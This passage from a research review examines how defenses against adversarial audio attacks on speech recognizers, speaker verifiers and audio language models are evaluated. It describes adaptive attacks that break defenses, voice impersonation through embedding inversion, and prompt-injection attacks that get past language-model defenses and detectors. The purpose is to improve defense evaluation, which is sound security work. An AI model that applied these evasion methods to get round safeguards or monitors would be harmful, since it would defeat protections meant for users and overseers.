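FraudWhistler applies the six chosen distortions to each recording, runs the speaker system on every version and summarizes how much the outputs vary. A one-class support vector machine, a classifier that learns the boundary around one kind of example, then classifies the recording as ordinary or not. The speaker system needs no retraining.

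The detector identified 98.7 percent of adversarial clips from five attacks and wrongly flagged about 6 percent of ordinary ones. Against an adaptive attacker, its accuracy was 84 percent in the worst case. If 16 percent of an attacker's clips get through and attempts are independent, the attacker has a 58 percent chance of succeeding at least once in five attempts.

Wang and colleagues' selection method may have favored distortions that their attack handled badly. They kept the ones that still left a gap under one fixed distortion limit, but a distortion can pass that test because the attacker's gradient is poor. This is a concern here because codecs and rounding needed BPDA and the other four use randomness. The Griffin-Lim result shows that the risk is real, since the adaptive attack was designed to close the gap but left a larger one than the oblivious attack did. A better attack might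 remove the advantage of some of the chosen distortions as well.

### Impersonation without a perturbation

Defenses for speaker systems have changed less than the models they protect. *A Study of the Removability of Speaker-Adversarial Perturbations* (2025) still lists compression, smoothing, added noise and filtering among the methods for removing perturbations, along with newer generative models. Some attacks no longer use a perturbation that these methods could remove.

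Chen and colleagues tested their transformations against speech synthesized to sound like an enrolled user. Without a defense, 96 percent of the synthetic clips passed as that user, and 66 to 95 percent still passed after the transformations, even though the attacker had not adapted to them. The transformations have little effect here because the imitated voice is present throughout the recording.

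Hwang and colleagues showed in 2026 that an attacker may not need a sample of the victim's voice. They trained a model that turns speaker embeddings back into speech, then used the verifier's scores to find an embedding close to the victim's. If embeddings had only two numbers, for example, an attacker who scored 0.6 with a recording whose embedding is (1, 0) and 0.8 with one whose embedding is (0, 1) could work out that the victim's embedding is (0.6, 0.8). Real embeddings are much longer, so a few dozen scores give only an approximate answer, but that can be enough to pass the verifier's threshold. Their most efficient attack succeeded up to 91.65 percent of the time with 50 queries.

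Hiding the scores would stop this version of the attack. Occam, an older attack, needs only the final decision, but according to Hwang and colleagues it uses at least 10,000 queries, which a service could notice or block.

*Tubes Among Us* reports that people can reliably impersonate other speakers to an identification model without a computer, by talking through a tube that changes the resonances of their voice. The finding extends to liveness detection, which is meant to tell a live person from a loudspeaker.

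## How evaluations of audio defenses go wrong

Researchers have tested audio defenses with different models and attacks, and on anywhere from ten clips to several thousand, so the success rates cannot be ranked. The table compares the setups of twelve of the main tests. An attack should always work when the attacker can distort the recording without limit, and the last column shows whether it did.

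| Defense and first test | Model | Test material | Attacker's goal | Adaptive test by | Full success with unlimited distortion? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comparing recognizers, Zeng and colleagues | DeepSpeech | 2,400 attacked clips | Chosen sentence | Nobody | Not tested |
| Logit noising, Park, Ji and Kim | DeepSpeech | 500 clips per attack | Chosen sentence | Nobody | Not tested |
| Temporal dependency, Yang and colleagues | DeepSpeech | 50 clips from each of two datasets | Chosen sentence | Same team, then Tramèr and colleagues | No for the first team, yes for the second |
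| Noise and word voting, Olivier and Raj | DeepSpeech2 | 100 clips | Chosen sentence or errors | Same team | Nearly |
| Dompteur, Eisenhofer and colleagues | Kaldi | 50 clips, one target | Chosen sentence | Same team | Yes at the weakest setting, never at the strongest |
| WaveGuard, Hussain and colleagues | DeepSpeech | 100 clips, four targets | Chosen sentence | Same team | Not tested |
| DistriBlock, Pizarro and colleagues | Seven recognizers | 100 clips per recognizer | Chosen sentence | Same team | Nearly, at about −13 dB |
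| AudioPure, Wu and colleagues | Command classifier | One-second clips | Any wrong label | Same team (outsiders only for speaker verification) | Yes, at −26 dB |
| Neural codecs, Prescott and colleagues | Whisper, wav2vec 2.0 | 500 clips | Errors | Same team | Not tested |
| Feature compression with adversarial training, Chen and colleagues | AudioNet | 1,000 clips | Any wrong speaker | Same team | No at first, then nearly |
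| Learned noise, Bai and colleagues | ECAPA-TDNN | 4,000 comparisons | Passing as the target speaker | Same team | Not tested |
| Added noise, Peri and colleagues | Audio language model | Harmful spoken questions | A harmful answer | Same team | No (68%) |

Only one of the twelve defenses, temporal dependency, has faced an adaptive attack by outsiders on its original task, and they broke it. Nine others have faced adaptive attacks on their original tasks only from the teams that proposed them, and two have faced none. Bai and colleagues also attacked AudioPure adaptively, but on speaker verification rather than its original task. In four cases, the proposing team's attack failed even with unlimited distortion, and in five more nobody tried unlimited distortion. For most of these defenses, the published tests therefore cannot show whether a low attack success rate reflects a strong defense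 or a weak attack.

### Oblivious attacks and old recognizers

Tramèr and colleagues consider it easy to defend against an attacker who doesn't know about the defense. They recommend moving such results to an appendix. Oblivious tests also depend heavily on which attack the researcher picks, as Liao and colleagues found when they retested older defenses on Whisper-small with 999 English recordings. They computed every attack on the undefended recognizer. MI-FGSM resembles PGD, but each step partly continues in the direction of the earlier ones. The table shows the word error rate:

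| Defense | No attack | PGD | MI-FGSM | VMI-FGSM | Change to speech features |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.8% | 61.1% | 77.7% | 78.8% | 75.4% |
| Low-pass filter | 6.5% | 16.3% | 39.2% | 42.0% | 68.4% |
| WaveGuard's preprocessing | 6.8% | 15.5% | 32.3% | 55.4% | 57.0% |
| AudioPure | 6.2% | 8.4% | 27.3% | 42.4% | 70.9% |
| PVP Vote | 4.8% | 45.6% | 76.1% | 78.3% | 78.6% |

Although neither PGD nor VMI-FGSM takes AudioPure into account, AudioPure does as poorly as a low-pass filter under VMI-FGSM. A test with PGD alone would make AudioPure seem to solve the problem and to be clearly better than the filter.

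One of the study's results is probably an error. On Mandarin speech, AudioPure raised the character error rate for ordinary recordings from 6.3 to 27.7 percent. But when an attack placed adversarial noise before the speech, the error rate after AudioPure was only 6.0 percent. Adding such noise should not cut the error rate by more than three quarters.

Retests like this are rare. The 2025 survey *Investigating Vulnerabilities and Defenses Against Audio-Visual Attacks* still lists DeepSpeech as WaveGuard's recognizer and spoken commands as AudioPure's task. Of the eight speech recognition tests in the first table, five used a version of DeepSpeech and only two included Whisper or wav2vec 2.0. Nobody appears to have published a targeted adaptive attack on another team's defense of Whisper. The closest is Roh and colleagues' attack on audio language models through Opus compression.

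### Searches that stop too early or go the wrong way

An attack can seem to have converged long before it has done all it can. Tramèr and colleagues showed this with an image defense that combines several deliberately diverse classifiers. It started with 48 percent accuracy under attack, and they lowered that in stages:

- Steps three times as large cut accuracy to 26 percent.
- With 50 steps it fell to 20 percent, and with 250 steps to 10 percent. More steps made no difference.
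- Running the attack three times on each image cut it to 7 percent.
- A different attack, which starts from a badly distorted image and moves back toward the original, cut it to 5 percent and, after a few repeats, to zero.

An evaluator who checked only the number of steps would have stopped at 10 percent. The teams that tested Dompteur and AudioPure relied on a similar check, arguing that their attacks had stopped improving.

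Varying an attack's settings doesn't reveal a fault that every version shares. Before their main tests of neural codecs, Prescott and colleagues varied the number of steps, the number of random draws and the amount of noise on 50 clips, and the pattern of results stayed the same. The fault was that every version used the identity function as a stand-in when computing gradients.

Evaluators can also average at the wrong point in an attack. One randomized image defense kept about 57 percent accuracy when its developers computed several perturbations separately and averaged the finished results. When Tramèr and colleagues instead included the random operation in the gradient calculation at every step, accuracy fell to 43.9 percent, close to the undefended model's 42.5 percent.

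Sometimes the attack software makes a defense look stronger than it is. Croce and colleagues found that a standard attack program returns the original image when it cannot find an adversarial one. The developers of one defense had run this program on a robust model and then tested their own system on the resulting images, most of which were therefore unchanged. The defense had 60.9 percent accuracy in this test but 52.2 percent on images that the attack had altered, slightly less than the 53.9 percent of the model it was meant to improve.

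Other researchers can find such mistakes only if they have the attack's code as well as the defense's. Tramèr and colleagues could get the defense code for all thirteen defenses they studied, but not the attack code for temporal dependency. Chen and colleagues released SpeakerGuard, a platform with attacks, defenses and the usual methods for adaptive tests of speaker recognition systems. But publishing code does not guarantee that anyone will use it, as the lack of new attacks on Dompteur shows.

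### Too few clips and target sentences

The adaptive attack on Dompteur succeeded on 2 of 50 recordings at a margin of 12 dB. Even if the attack was as strong as possible, the 95 percent confidence interval for its success rate runs from 0.5 to 14 percent. Larger samples can also be too small to rank similar defenses. In the first adaptive test by Prescott and colleagues, with 500 clips and a limit of −40 dB, Whisper's word error rate was 8.7 percent with the DAC codec and 10.8 percent with Mimi. The margins of error were 1.2 and 1.3 points, so the ranges overlap. More clips would narrow these ranges but would not correct for a weak attack.

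The choice of target sentences can matter as much as the number of clips. Hussain and colleagues used four, ranging from "hey google" (10 characters) to "hey google cancel my medical appointment" (40 characters). Carlini and Wagner found that each extra letter made the perturbation about 0.1 dB louder. At that rate, the longer phrase would need a perturbation about 3 dB louder, which is more than the increase needed to evade WaveGuard's filter. Eisenhofer and colleagues used a single target sentence for all their attacks on Dompteur. Neither team tried the targets that are hardest for a detector that compares transcripts, such as the speaker's own sentence with one word changed.

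### False alarms among a million commands

Suppose a voice assistant receives a million commands a day, ten of them adversarial. A detector with a false positive rate of 1 percent flags 1 percent of the other 999,990 commands, or about 10,000 a day. At that rate, the best detector in the tests by Bai and colleagues caught 96.6 percent of oblivious attacks. If $\pi$ is the share of adversarial commands, $d$ the detection rate and $f$ the false positive rate, the chance that an alarm is real is

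$$\frac{\pi d}{\pi d+(1-\pi)f}=\frac{0.00001\times 0.966}{0.00001\times 0.966+0.99999\times 0.01}\approx 0.001$$

There are about a thousand false alarms for each real one. For half of the alarms to be real, the false positive rate would have to be about 1 in 100,000.

Existing tests are too small to demonstrate such a rate. If a detector raises no false alarms on $n$ ordinary clips, the true rate is below about $3/n$ with 95 percent confidence. Showing a rate below 1 in 100,000 would take 300,000 ordinary clips with no false alarms. Hussain and colleagues acknowledge that voice assistants need an extremely low rate and recommend mel inversion because it caught the most attacks at such rates. But they had only 100 ordinary clips, so the lowest rate they could measure above zero was 1 percent.

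The acceptable rate of false alarms depends on their consequences. At a rate of 1 percent, someone who gives a voice assistant 20 commands a day would get a false alarm about every five days. That may be tolerable if the assistant only asks for confirmation, but 1 percent is far too high if a false alarm makes a bank block the customer's account.

### Distortion measures that don't match hearing

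Most of the tests limit or report the size of the perturbation, as a stand-in for how noticeable it is. Bai and colleagues provide an example of how misleading this can be. They passed clean LibriSpeech recordings through a neural codec called SpeechTokenizer and, separately, added plain noise. They measured the signal-to-distortion ratio, which compares energies much as SNR does, and used a network to predict how listeners would rate the quality:

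| Version | Signal-to-distortion ratio | Predicted quality rating |
|---|---|---|
| Original | n/a | 4.2 |
| SpeechTokenizer | 1.4 dB | 3.9 |
| Plain noise | 14.9 dB | 2.0 |

The codec changed the audio far more than the noise did, measured by energy, but the predicted quality of its output was almost as high as the original's. The codec probably rebuilds the sound with different fine timing, so the samples no longer line up even though the speech sounds similar. A minimum SNR would rule out the codec's change but allow the noise.

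For the same reason, Liao and colleagues could not find a common size limit for attacks that add noise, put a sound before the speech or rebuild the whole recording. They used three automatic quality predictors instead and discarded any attack setting that scored below 2.5 on one of them. Ordinary recordings scored 3.1 to 3.8, so this rule still allows a noticeable loss of quality. An attacker could also optimize against the predictors, because they are neural networks.

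Listening tests avoid these problems but need a comparison with ordinary clips. When the ten volunteers in the same study heard attacked clips without the originals, they found no significant distortion in 92 percent of them. That part of the test included no ordinary clips, so it is unclear how often the volunteers would have reported distortion in those. In Qin and colleagues' test, people heard noise in 19 percent of untouched recordings.

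### The record for images and language models

Few researchers have attacked other people's audio defenses, but many have attacked other people's image defenses, often successfully. Athalye and colleagues studied nine defenses from a 2018 machine-learning conference. Seven relied on obfuscated gradients, and the team broke six of these completely and one partly. The other two used adversarial training and kept 47 and 15 percent accuracy under attack.

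Developers responded by running their own adaptive attacks. According to Tramèr and colleagues, almost no defense papers included one in 2017, about a third did in 2018, and nearly all did by 2020. Tramèr and colleagues still got past all thirteen defenses they examined, twelve for images and one for speech. They chose the defenses to illustrate different ideas, not at random, but they reported the result for every one they initially chose. In 2022 Croce and colleagues tested nine image defenses that adjust the input or the model while it is running. All nine were less robust than their developers had reported, and four made the underlying model weaker. One of the nine took 518 times as long to run as the undefended model. Its developers had reported 51 percent accuracy under attack, but Croce and colleagues measured 3.7 percent.

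The same pattern appeared with language models. Nasr and colleagues found in 2025 that many developers tested defenses only on fixed lists of known attack prompts. Two defenses that repeat or highlight the user's instructions let through as few as 1 percent of these attacks but more than 95 percent of adaptive ones. Against a model trained to resist malicious instructions in its input, the success rate was 2 percent for fixed attacks and 96 percent for adaptive ones. Four detectors that flag suspicious inputs, as audio detectors do, let through between 71 and more than 90 percent of attacks once the attacker could see their scores.

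Hiding part of a defense helped only a little. One detector ran the model a second time with a secret replacement for the user's request and checked whether the same actions occurred. Attacks succeeded 76 percent of the time when the attackers did not know about this method and 95 percent when they did. People also did better than automated search, which succeeded 69 percent of the time on a selected set of cases, while more than 500 participants together succeeded on every case. This may matter for audio language models because a person can try spoken instructions without computing a perturbation.

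These reviews show that surviving the developer's own adaptive attack is weak evidence that a defense works, because almost all of the thirteen defenses that Tramèr and colleagues got past had already faced such an attack. The reviews do not prove that untested audio defenses will fail.

### Is speech harder to attack than images?

Hussain and colleagues argue that results from image classification do not carry over to speech recognition. To fool an image classifier before and after a transformation, an attacker needs the same wrong label twice, whereas fooling a speech recognizer requires every letter of the target transcript to be right both times. The recognizer's output for each moment also depends on the surrounding audio. Hussain and colleagues expect these extra conditions to force attackers to use louder perturbations. They also found that perturbations computed on an undefended recognizer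 did not work on a defended one, even when loud, although such attacks often work on images.

The attack on temporal dependency is strong evidence against this argument. Tramèr and colleagues had to control the transcripts of the whole clip and three opening segments at the same time, yet the median perturbation became only about 1 dB louder. An attacker has a lot of freedom to meet such conditions because a five-second clip has 80,000 samples and DeepSpeech produces only 250 outputs for it, or 320 adjustable samples per output.

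WaveGuard's own results support this conclusion. Evading the filter took about 1 dB of extra distortion, while evading LPC took almost 29 dB. If long outputs were the main obstacle, all the transformations should have been hard to evade. The recognizer and the set of target sentences were the same for every transformation, so the difference must come from the transformations or from how well the attack handled them. Perturbations made against the undefended recognizer failed, but that result applies only to oblivious attacks, because an adaptive attacker would not use those perturbations.

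The argument is more convincing as a claim about computation, because forcing an exact sentence usually takes many more steps than changing a label. A researcher can therefore more easily stop too early and overestimate a defense. For untargeted attacks, long outputs help the attacker, because each additional word is another chance to cause an error. The argument does not apply to speaker verification, where the attacker only has to raise one score.

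A direct test would use one transformation with an accurate gradient and vary only the length of the target sentence. If Hussain and colleagues are right, the extra distortion needed to evade the defense should grow with each added word. Nobody appears to have published such a test.

### Tests that a credible claim should pass

- The main result comes from an attack designed for this defense, on a recognizer that people currently use.
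- The attack always succeeds with unlimited distortion, and the researchers report how much distortion it needed.
- More steps, new starting points, a second gradient stand-in and a different type of attack do not improve the result.
- Random noise of the same size does much less damage than the attack.
- The test includes hundreds of recordings and many target sentences, some only one word away from the original speech, and gives margins of error.
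- For a detector, the researchers report how many attacks it catches at a false positive rate low enough for the intended use, and they measure that rate on enough ordinary recordings.
- Listeners judge a mix of attacked and ordinary clips without hearing the originals alongside.
- The researchers publish the code for the attack as well as the defense, and at least one other team has tried to break it.
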